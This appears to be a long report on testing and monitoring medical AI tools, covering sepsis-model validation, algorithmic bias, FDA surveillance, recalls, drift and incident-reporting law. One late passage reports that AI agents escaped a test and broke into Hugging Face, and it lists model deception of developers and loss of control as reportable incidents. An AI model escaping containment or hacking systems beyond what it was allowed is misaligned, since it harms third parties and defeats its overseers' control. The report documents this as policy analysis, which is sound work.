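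Some failures remain hidden even in a silent trial. If the model flags a patient with sepsis whom every doctor misses, and she recovers or dies without cultures or antibiotics, she doesn't count as having sepsis under the definition both studies used. The model's most valuable alert is then counted as a false alarm. A silent trial also can't show whether staff would act on alerts or whether patients would benefit. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that an Epic sepsis model saves lives. It compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced alerts from the first version, and reported 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital afterward. They consider the study open to serious bias, partly because staff looking harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate without saving anyone.

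The best time for a hospital to run a silent trial is before it starts using a tool. The four health systems could not run both versions silently, because their staff already depended on the alerts.

### A score that predicted cost

A hospital can test a tool thoroughly and still miss a serious fault if it checks the tool against the wrong outcome. American health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one typical of those affecting millions of people. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7%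 to 46.5%.

Finding the gap required only the scores, the patients' race and their health records, not access to the model's internals. The gap arose because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict what a patient would cost. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. The gap alone does not reveal this cause, because the algorithm might instead have lacked data on Black patients or given too much weight to something more common among White patients.

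Suppose two women have the same kidney disease and diabetes. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $20,000 a year. The other struggles to get appointments, and her care costs $12,000 (the numbers are invented). A model that predicts cost will rank the first woman higher, and a health system that validated the score against spending would conclude that it worked well. Improving the model's cost predictions would make it reproduce the difference in access more closely.

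To find the cause, someone had to know what the model was trained to predict. A developer can provide this outside-the-box information in one sentence of documentation. Without it, a hospital could still get a strong hint from the model's outputs. If patients of different races with the same score have similar bills but different levels of illness, the score probably tracks spending.

Hospitals now often test tools separately for different groups. Wong and colleagues tested the second sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no large differences beyond those expected from each group's rate of sepsis. Such testing is useful, but it would not necessarily reveal a fault like the one in the care-management algorithm. The study's definition of sepsis depends on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics. If doctors miss sepsis more often in one group, the missed cases will not be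 recorded as sepsis, and a model that also misses them will look accurate.

### What vendors must tell hospitals

Since January 2025, federal rules have required some of the documentation that would help with local testing. The rules apply to certified health-record software, which American hospitals need to take part in certain Medicare programmes. A vendor that supplies a predictive tool with that software, such as a sepsis alert, must manage the tool's risks and show users 31 pieces of information about it, often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer tested it, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain it.

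The requirement is about to end. In December 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed to remove 34 of its 60 criteria, revise seven and drop the model card. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the agency thought the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final rule, released on 26 October 2026, as significantly scaled back. The rule removes only 14 criteria, but it still ends the model card and risk-management requirements on 28 December 2026.

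ONC argues that clinicians rarely opened model cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most people who commented on the cards opposed removing them. Some replied that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who choose and monitor tools, so bedside use is a poor measure of their value. This is a good reply, because a description of training data is much more useful to a committee planning a silent trial than to a doctor in the middle of a shift. Nonalgorithmic notes that many tools built into health records fall outside the FDA's review of devices, which leaves only the rule against discrimination.

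A model card cannot replace a test. Epic's information sheet gave an AUROC for the first sepsis model that was correct under Epic's definition of sepsis. Hospitals would have found it more useful to know that Epic had relied on billing codes, because they could then have asked how the model performed under a clinical definition. A plain statement that the care-management algorithm predicted cost might have been enough to make a buyer suspicious.

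From the end of December, a hospital that wants this information will have to get it from the vendor. Nonalgorithmic advises writing the 31 items into the purchase contract and asking for them again with every update, though a large health system can insist on such terms more easily than a rural hospital can. Some vendors already share a lot. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic gives its customers full details of how it developed the second sepsis model.

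### Hospitals too small to test

Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital adopting the second sepsis model validate it locally. This is sound advice for the sites they studied, which all had research staff and tens of thousands of patients. Even there, validation takes considerable work. At Mass General Brigham, staff matched the model's inputs to their own records, retrained it on about 250,000 past visits, wrote queries to identify sepsis under three definitions, and checked a sample of 35 charts by hand.

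Two of the nine hospitals in that silent trial were critical access hospitals, a federal category for small, mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 11,215 visits in five and a half months, so they would need about ten years to reach 250,000. They had 102 sepsis cases under the broadest definition and 19 under the narrowest. One hospital of that size might see 50 cases in half a year. If the tool caught 30 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 73%, and the hospital would learn almost nothing about how well the tool worked for any particular group of patients. These two hospitals could use a large system's data and staff, which an independent hospital would not have.

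The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) says that some rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff to monitor AI tools, and that many have therefore not adopted any. The association wants vendors to be responsible for keeping their tools reliable after sale. Yet it also asked the FDA not to apply evaluation standards to certain decision-support tools whose recommendations a clinician can review independently. If the FDA agreed, and hospitals could not test those tools either, no one would be required to test them.

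If careful use required a full local test, many small hospitals would have to give up such tools or use them negligently. It is unclear whether their patients would lose anything, because no trial has shown that the second sepsis model saves lives. For a tool with proven benefits, though, the requirement could harm patients by leading hospitals to give it up.

Small hospitals could share the work of testing an algorithm. The four health systems each ran the same analysis on their own patients and combined only the results, so no patient data left any site. A group of rural hospitals could do the same, with a university or the vendor writing the analysis. They would need partners with similar patients, because an average across very different hospitals would hide the variation that makes local tests necessary.

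A hospital can also do a smaller check by itself. If a nurse reviews the charts behind 100 alerts and finds sepsis in 20, the share of correct alerts is probably between 13% and 29%. The hospital could then decide whether its staff can handle the false alarms, and repeat the count after each update to the tool. It would not know how many cases the tool had missed, because finding those requires reading the charts of patients who never set off an alert.

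## Surveillance of medical AI after it is sold

A small hospital that cannot test its AI tools properly depends on others to notice when one goes wrong. Post-market surveillance, the systematic monitoring of a product's performance and harms after it goes on sale, is supposed to meet that need. For AI devices, it also has to make up for a lack of evidence before sale. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found that hardly any reach the market with evidence about patient outcomes.

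Regulators can learn about a device on sale in several ways. Manufacturers must report certain harms and malfunctions, and they announce recalls when they correct or withdraw a product. Registries pool records about one kind of device or treatment from many hospitals. Routine performance data, such as comparisons of a tool's outputs with later diagnoses, can show how often the tool is right. For AI devices, the FDA gets many reports and recall notices but very little performance data.

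### What companies have to report

Under American rules published in 1995, a manufacturer must tell the FDA about any death or serious injury that its device may have caused, and about any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. The manufacturer usually has 30 days to report, or five if it must act to prevent a substantial risk to public health. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which the FDA designed when most devices were hardware, such as stents and hip implants.

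*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined how well this system works for AI. The study linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products account for 594 of the reports. One is a laboratory machine that identifies microbes, sometimes wrongly, and the other is a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app.

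Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their breakdown by product type doesn't seem to support a figure that high, because the four largest of the 20 types together have 776 reports, or 82%. The 98% would make more sense if it referred to 5% of devices instead of five devices. Either way, a small share of devices produced most of the reports.

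The two products may have more reports because their makers are more diligent about reporting, as Babic and colleagues point out, or because they have more users, so the counts don't show that the products are bad. The database doesn't record how often anyone uses a device, so nobody can turn its counts into rates. A device with 300 reports from a million uses may be much safer than one with two reports from a hundred. One system for remotely monitoring patients' heart rhythms had only two reports, but both were about emergency alerts that never reached the staff who should have received them.

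Many reports also lack basic facts. None of the 943 gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32%, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. If an AI tool works in one hospital and fails in another, as the sepsis models did, a regulator who doesn't know where the failures happened will have trouble seeing the pattern.

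Each report is classed as a malfunction, an injury or a death. The two reports marked as deaths both concerned the glucose monitor, and according to both, the device had nothing to do with the death. In another case, a patient's heart analysis came back negative, but he later had serious chest pain and a scan showed that the result had been wrong. The company reported an injury, then found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake.

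Filling in the forms better would fix some of this, but not the mismatch between the categories and the way AI tools fail. Suppose a tool estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and she turns out not to have it. Nobody can tell from this whether the tool malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the tool gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, but no single case would show this. Nor would a single case show that a tool makes more errors with one ethnic group than another. Finding either problem requires comparing many outputs with outcomes, and a system for reporting individual events has no place to record the result.

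Babic and colleagues also describe a tool so unhelpful that the doctors in an emergency department ignore it. The doctors would have no reason to report it, so the manufacturer would have nothing to pass on. These reporting rules also don't apply to tools that the FDA doesn't regulate as devices, including many built into health records, though a doctor can still report a bad summary voluntarily.

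Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions in which people use the device. They also suggest that manufacturers check whether the device treats similar patients alike. These updates would at least cover problems that build up across patients, though a manufacturer can report only the changes it knows about.

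### What recalls count

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices through August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), a median of 458 days after FDA authorisation. They then looked for features associated with a higher risk of recall. Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and companies' safety notices announcing corrective action, which they obtained from regulators in 18 European countries.

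They give their results as hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means that devices with a feature face recall at twice the rate of otherwise similar devices without it. A credible interval gives the range in which the true ratio probably lies, according to their model:

| Feature | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware, compared with software alone | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 |
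| Safety notice in Europe but no report in MAUDE | 4.28 | 1.01 to 13.10 |
| Reported problem with how people used the device | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| Reported problem with too little information to classify | 3.09 | 0.90 to 12.87 |
| Both a European notice and a MAUDE report | 2.77 | 0.87 to 14.28 |
| No information on whether a clinical study existed, compared with having one | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

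The intervals are wide because Ren and colleagues had only 43 recalls with which to test more than 30 possible factors. Four of the six intervals include 1, so those four features may make no difference. The researchers still count them as increasing the risk, because they require only an 80% probability that the ratio is above 1. Their main conclusion, that missing information about clinical studies is associated with more recalls, is one of these weaker results.

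In the model, a typical radiology device with no reported problems has a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study (interval 1.6% to 16.8%) and a 3.7% chance if it had one (1.2% to 12.7%). The gap in the raw figures is larger, with companies recalling 7.8% of the devices that had no clinical study and 2.6% of those that had one. Clinical studies may well prevent recalls, but these data can't establish that.

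In the table's strongest result, companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only devices. This difference may have little to do with AI, because hardware can break in ways that software can't. The link between recalls and European notices is also partly circular, since a company that finds a fault may issue a notice in Europe and a recall in America for the same reason. Ren and colleagues recorded whether a device had a notice or report by August 2024, but not whether the notice or report came before the recall, so a regulator can't tell from the table which signals would have given a warning.

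Some recalls may have had no such warning. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE and no European notice. Some matches may have failed because product names differed, but anyone relying on those two sources would have missed about half of the recalled devices.

A second study, led by Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, found that 60 of the 950 devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024 had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Publicly traded companies sold about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Dai links this to a lack of clinical validation, which was more common among public companies' recalled devices than private companies'. But public companies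 may also have more customers to notice faults and more staff to deal with them, and the recall counts alone can't separate these explanations.

A recall happens only if a tool has a fault, someone notices it and traces it to the tool, and the company decides to act. The action can be as small as a software patch or a corrected label. A low number of recalls may therefore mean that tools are safe or that nobody is looking for faults. Epic's first sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan without a single malfunction to prompt a recall. Recalls are a poor measure of how often AI tools are wrong, though they are useful to hospitals that own the faulty product.

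### Drift and silent updates

A tool's performance can change after sale even if nobody touches the software. The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* lists several causes of this form of drift: hospitals replace their scanners, follow new procedures and treat different patients.

Computer scientists call it covariate shift when the mix of patients changes but the link between their features and the disease stays the same. Babic and colleagues imagine a glucose monitor trained on obese younger men but used by older, thinner men. In concept drift, the link itself changes, as it would for the zip-code cancer model once the toxic factory closed. A hospital can often detect covariate shift by comparing the ages, diagnoses and scanner types in this month's cases with last year's, but to detect concept drift it needs to know which patients turned out to be ill.

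The supplier can also change the tool. American rules generally require a company to seek new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but the company can assess smaller changes itself and record them in its own files. A radiologist may therefore use a new version without knowing it. If her hospital checks the tool's accuracy once a year, the figure will average results from several versions, and a month of poor accuracy can go unnoticed.

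### How many cases a hospital has to check

Suppose a tool gives a wrong answer in 2% of cases, and an update raises this to 3%. In a hospital that uses it 10,000 times a month, that means 100 more errors every month. To find out, staff have to check a sample of cases from before the update and another from after it. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, the number of cases needed in each sample is roughly

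n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the hospital an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With rates of 2% and 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 cases before the update and the same number after it.

If a second doctor checks 100 cases a week, each sample takes 38 weeks. A supplier that updates its tool every month will release eight more versions before the hospital finishes checking the first. The hospital could instead check 1,000 cases in the month before an update and 1,000 in the month after, but would then detect the rise only about three times in ten. Detecting even a doubling of errors, from 2% to 4%, takes about 1,140 cases in each sample.

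Hospitals can make this more manageable by sharing the work. If ten hospitals each check 380 cases, they can pool 3,800, provided they all use the same version of the tool and agree on what counts as an error.

They can also save a lot of work by running the old and new versions on the same past cases. Suppose only the new version is wrong in 1.5% of cases, and only the old one is wrong in 0.5%. The error rate rises by the same one percentage point, but about 1,570 cases are now enough to detect it. If the tool answers only yes or no, doctors need to look only at the roughly 31 cases where the versions disagree, because in the rest both are right or both are wrong.

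Comparing the old and new versions of a tool on past cases requires a supplier that announces updates and keeps both versions available long enough to compare them. The method also works badly for tools that write text. Epic's summary tool often gave a summary with a different meaning on a second run even without an update, so doctors would have to read most of the pairs of summaries. A comparison on past cases also can't detect that this year's patients are different.

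### Registries, repeat tests and expiring approvals

Radiologists have gone furthest in sharing data. The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI, which compares the outputs of imaging tools with the findings in radiologists' reports. A hospital can see whether a tool agrees with radiologists less often there than at other hospitals, without anyone inspecting the model. However, radiologists may see the tool's answer before writing their reports, and if they accept a wrong answer, the registry will record an agreement.

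*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, from the think tank Paragon Health Institute, proposes a cheaper check for tools that adapt as they take in new data. The company would periodically rerun its tool on the test data it originally used to get the tool onto the market, to confirm that the results are still acceptable. The hospital would never see the program's code, and the company would not need the hospital's patient data. Tests would be frequent at first, then rarer for tools that stay stable, so that effort goes to the unstable ones.

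Such repeat tests would catch an update that damages a tool's performance on familiar cases, but they would miss most changes in the patient population because the test cases stay the same. A company could also, deliberately or not, tune its updates to do well on a test it knows. Paragon allows for extra testing on hospitals' data. For tools whose outputs vary by design, such as language models, it also calls for hospitals to pool summary data on errors and harms in a shared registry. A drop in accuracy would then suggest a problem with the tool if it appeared everywhere, and a local problem if it appeared at only one hospital.

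Under a pre-agreed change plan, a company tells the FDA in its application which changes it expects to make to a device, how it will test each one and what results would be good enough. If the FDA agrees, the company can make those changes without a new application. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* calls these plans the most significant innovation in the FDA's rules for AI, which had been written for devices that stay the same after sale, such as hip implants. But the company runs the tests itself, and the tests may not represent a particular hospital's patients. The hospital still needs to know the date of each change so it can compare its own results before and after.

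MedTech Dive reports that Dai has suggested the FDA could revoke a clearance after five years if the company has no public clinical data, no validation since the device went on sale and no proof that it works in practice. Companies now lose nothing if they never study their devices, so a deadline would give them a strong reason to start. But five years is a long time for tools whose recalls typically come in the second year. Regulators would also have to be willing to take away a device that hospitals depend on.

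### Who should do the monitoring

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use, including how to detect and respond to changes over time, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The FDA received more than 100 comments. Hospitals and manufacturers agreed that some monitoring is necessary, but each group largely wanted to avoid taking on new duties itself.

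The American Hospital Association wanted the FDA to set standards for how vendors measure performance, what result should trigger a closer look and what users must be told. It also asked for new fields in MAUDE to record unstable outputs and differences between the training data and the patients a tool now serves. The amount of monitoring would depend on a device's risk. In return, companies with detailed monitoring plans could get several uses of a device cleared in fewer applications. The American College of Surgeons also supported monitoring, as long as vendors rather than surgeons do it, MedTech Dive reports.

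Manufacturers replied that existing rules are enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes the trade group AdvaMed, which wants the FDA to rely on the quality management systems that all device companies must already have. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association said these systems cover areas including customer feedback, complaints and defective products. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, said manufacturers already study device logs and complaints.

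A manufacturer that took its duty to monitor feedback seriously could look for drift without any new rule, but complaints are a poor way to find it. A doctor who sees one wrong answer usually can't tell that errors have risen from 2% to 3%, so she has no reason to report a rise. Device logs can show that the inputs have changed, but usually not which patients turned out to be ill.

The Medical Device Manufacturers Association also argued that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may carry less risk and need no post-market monitoring. But locking a model removes only one cause of drift, and a locked model can't adjust when its patients change, as they did at Michigan early in the pandemic.

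Hospitals can't leave all the monitoring to vendors. The vendor knows which version was running on a given day, but the hospital has the records that show who was ill. A workable rule would probably require the vendor to announce every change and run the analysis, and the hospital to supply outcomes in an agreed format. That would suit small hospitals better than having to monitor the tools alone, though some lack the staff even to export records.

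Patients asked for things that neither side had stressed. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that when a device goes wrong, patients may face extra visits, extra tests and distress, which the usual measures rarely capture. Dan Noyes, who works on healthcare AI and has a chronic illness, wanted companies to disclose when they update a model. Disclosure would help hospitals as much as patients, since neither can look for the effects of a change they don't know about.

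### What the FDA has done since

Before it asked for comments, the FDA had already published draft guidance in January 2025 recommending that manufacturers have a plan for monitoring performance after sale, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the draft was still not final in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the next twelve months. Even final guidance is normally a recommendation, and companies may achieve its aims in other ways.

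The agency also plans draft guidance on generative AI. In a discussion paper issued in August, FDA (2026) asked, among other questions, how to monitor generative AI devices after sale. The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which supports the idea. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, about five times as many as the FDA had received a year earlier.

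The FDA has also started to fund better methods. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes a contract to test, on a million examinations, whether a "jury" of language models can judge AI-written radiology reports. If it can, checking 3,800 cases after every update could become cheap enough to be routine. However, the models might miss the same errors as the tool they judge, so radiologists would have to keep checking a sample of their judgments.

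The most direct response came in late 2026, when the FDA hired ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that ECRI will analyse about a year of data from a group of American hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027. If data collection starts only then, it will end in spring 2028. A tool updated monthly would change a dozen times in that year, so the dashboards will need to show which version produced each result.

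None of these steps yet requires manufacturers to measure how often their devices are wrong in ordinary use. Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, has advised hospitals to decide before they introduce a tool how they will detect a failure and who may take the tool out of use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Hospitals could also decide in advance how large a rise in errors would justify switching the tool off, and check whether they review enough cases to notice a rise of that size.

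## Incident reports and what they can establish

A hospital that checks a few hundred AI outputs a month will probably never see an error that happens once in 50,000 uses. But across all the hospitals that use the same tool, someone may see it every week and could warn the others. An incident report describes one event in which a tool caused harm or nearly did. Anyone who sees the event can write one without access to the tool's internals, but reports are much better at exposing some kinds of harm than others.

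### A rare injury and a common one

A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women. Some of these women had babies whose hands or feet were attached almost directly to the trunk, an injury so rare that most doctors had never seen it. In 1961 William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, linked three such births to the drug. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, collected more cases and warned the manufacturer, which withdrew the drug in West Germany within two weeks. By then it had injured thousands of babies.

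A few reports were enough because hardly anything else caused this injury. Suppose it normally affects one birth in 100,000 (an illustrative figure). A doctor who attends 500 births would expect 0.005 cases, and the chance of seeing three by coincidence would be about one in 48 million.

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. The drug caused heart attacks, which are common among the older people who took it. Suppose 1% of a doctor's 500 older patients have a heart attack each year, and rofecoxib doubles the risk for the 50 who take it. The doctor would expect 5.5 heart attacks a year instead of 5, and would have no particular reason to report any of them as a side effect.

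Controlled trials exposed the danger. In a trial published in 2000, patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks than patients on another painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the patients taking it, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. A later trial, which tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, included a placebo group. Of 1,287 patients on the drug, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004. Without the drug, about 20 of the 46 would probably have escaped harm, but nobody could have identified which 20 by examining the cases one at a time.

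A single incident report can establish more about an AI tool if the failure was rare before people used the tool. Lawyers almost never invented court cases before they had language models, so one brief full of invented cases is convincing evidence against the tool. But hurried doctors have always overlooked allergies, so if an AI summary leaves one out and the patient has a reaction, a report of the event can't show whether such reactions are more common with the tool than without it.

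### Comparing one product's reports with the rest

Drug regulators collect reports by the million and search them for patterns. One method is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose a regulator has 200 reports about a new drug, of which 20 mention liver failure, and 20,000 reports about all other drugs, of which 100 mention it (the numbers are invented). The ratio is

(20 / 200) / (100 / 20,000) = 0.10 / 0.005 = 20.

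Liver failure is therefore 20 times as common among the new drug's reports as among the others. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean that patients on the drug are 20 times as likely to have liver failure, because the calculation divides by the number of reports, not the number of patients. The 20 cases might have occurred among 2,000 patients, a rate of 1%, or among 2 million, a rate of 0.001%.

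The ratio can also change when the danger does not. If a news story about rashes prompts 1,800 people to report rashes from the new drug, liver failure will make up 20 of 2,000 reports, and the ratio will fall from 20 to 2. If the story is instead about liver failure and prompts doctors to send in 20 old cases, the ratio will rise to about 36. And if doctors don't suspect the drug, as with many of the heart attacks in patients taking rofecoxib, they may file too few reports to produce a signal.

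Calculating such a ratio for AI tools would require many reports that name the product and describe failures in the same terms. The reports that device makers must send the FDA are too incomplete for most AI products. Reports on language models would also need to record the model version.

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many incidents go unreported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the reporting systems of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The AI industry has no comparable estimate. A bird leaves evidence on an aircraft even if the pilot doesn't report the collision, whereas an omission from a summary leaves nothing for an inspector to find later.

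### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

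The FAA responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report hazards and mistakes, including their own. NASA analysts may call a reporter for details. They then remove names and anything else that could identify the reporter before adding the report to the database.

Reporters also get limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days, the FAA normally won't fine her or suspend her licence, even if it learns of the violation from another source. It can still record the violation. Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents don't qualify, and neither do pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

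NASA does not regulate airlines, so it cannot punish the people who send it reports. Wei and Heim call the arrangement the gold standard for voluntary reporting, and think NASA's neutrality helped pilots trust it. NASA also sends urgent warnings to people who can fix a hazard, puts the anonymised reports in a public database and issues a monthly newsletter. If the system had existed in 1974, the United crew's account could have reached TWA's pilots before they flew the same approach.

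The reports can't show how common a mistake is, and NASA warns against using them for that. Immunity also influences which mistakes people report, because a pilot benefits most from reporting an error that the FAA might discover anyway. These limits matter little if the aim is to learn how a mistake happens and what could prevent it, since one detailed account may be enough.

### Designs for learning and designs for punishment

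Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides, dams and healthcare. They describe each system by seven choices. The last two columns apply these choices to the aviation system and to SB 53, the law on advanced AI that California passed in 2025:

| Choice | Options | Aviation system | California's AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Some of both |
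| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, outsiders, governments | Aviation workers to NASA | AI developers and the public to a state agency |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far the danger got | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Mostly severe harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
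| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Known to the state, not to the public |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Sharing and publication | Sharing within government, with possible fines for not reporting |

Wei and Heim find that systems that pursue both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals usually call for opposite choices. Learning about small mistakes depends on voluntary reports, and people will submit fewer of them if the recipient can fine them, but a regulator can hold a company responsible only if it can identify the company and act against it. A government that wants both may have to build two systems, as the United States has done for aviation. Alongside NASA's system, the FAA takes mandatory reports and runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

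The conflict is strongest when the person reporting also risks punishment. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that products become safer when users and outsiders can report to a regulator, especially one that can act on the reports. Users and patients have less to fear from reporting, and they may know things that professionals don't. In one emergency department, staff reports identified the most incidents, but patients and families reported some that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. If a patient being assessed for a kidney transplant saw a summary that left out the assessment, she could spot the omission at once.

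In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose that the law require reports only of severe, narrowly defined AI events and let people report lesser harms voluntarily. They warn that a broad or vague duty to report would discourage people from taking part and fill the system with poor reports. But a narrow duty won't turn up many everyday errors, so almost everything a profession could learn about ordinary use would come from voluntary reports.

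### Public databases and secret reports

Several private groups run public collections of AI incidents, of which the AI Incident Database is probably the best known. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors decide which to publish. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches the web for news reports of AI incidents. Wei and Heim call the private databases a good first step but say they often lack the information needed to prevent a repeat. Industry and government contribute little, and most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

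A collection that depends on news coverage and volunteers also leans towards incidents that make a good story. It will probably include a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice, but probably not a summary that grades valve disease as moderate instead of severe, particularly if a cardiologist catches the error before it causes harm.

Governments have begun to require reports from the companies that build the most capable models. In California, these developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which California Assembly staff describe in their bill analysis as a risk that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), they also include loss of control of a model that causes death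 or injury. A few other events count too, such as certain cases in which a model deceives its developer.

California's law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will apply to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

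The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. DLA Piper (2025) quotes its definition of a serious incident, which covers one person's death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that the act has one reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems and another for providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the second duty. The main deadlines are:

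| Rules | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | The same, with imminent danger to life | 24 hours |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

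In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the breach fell outside California's law. OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that European law covered this breach but may not cover the next one.

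The European rules have at least two gaps, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The duty to report begins when a company puts a model on the market, but an unreleased research model was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The code also sets no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways but causes no concrete harm. Aviation workers would call that a near miss, the kind of event NASA's reporting system was built to collect. OpenAI did report the incident on the German wiki, even though the intruding agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm.

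### What a user can learn from the filed reports

A doctor or lawyer can learn almost nothing from the reports that companies file under these laws. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain California's reports through records requests. State legislators and the governor can see them, though possibly without the parts that companies call trade secrets. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish its own report on the incidents, but it may describe them only in general terms. In Europe, too, companies report to regulators and not to users.

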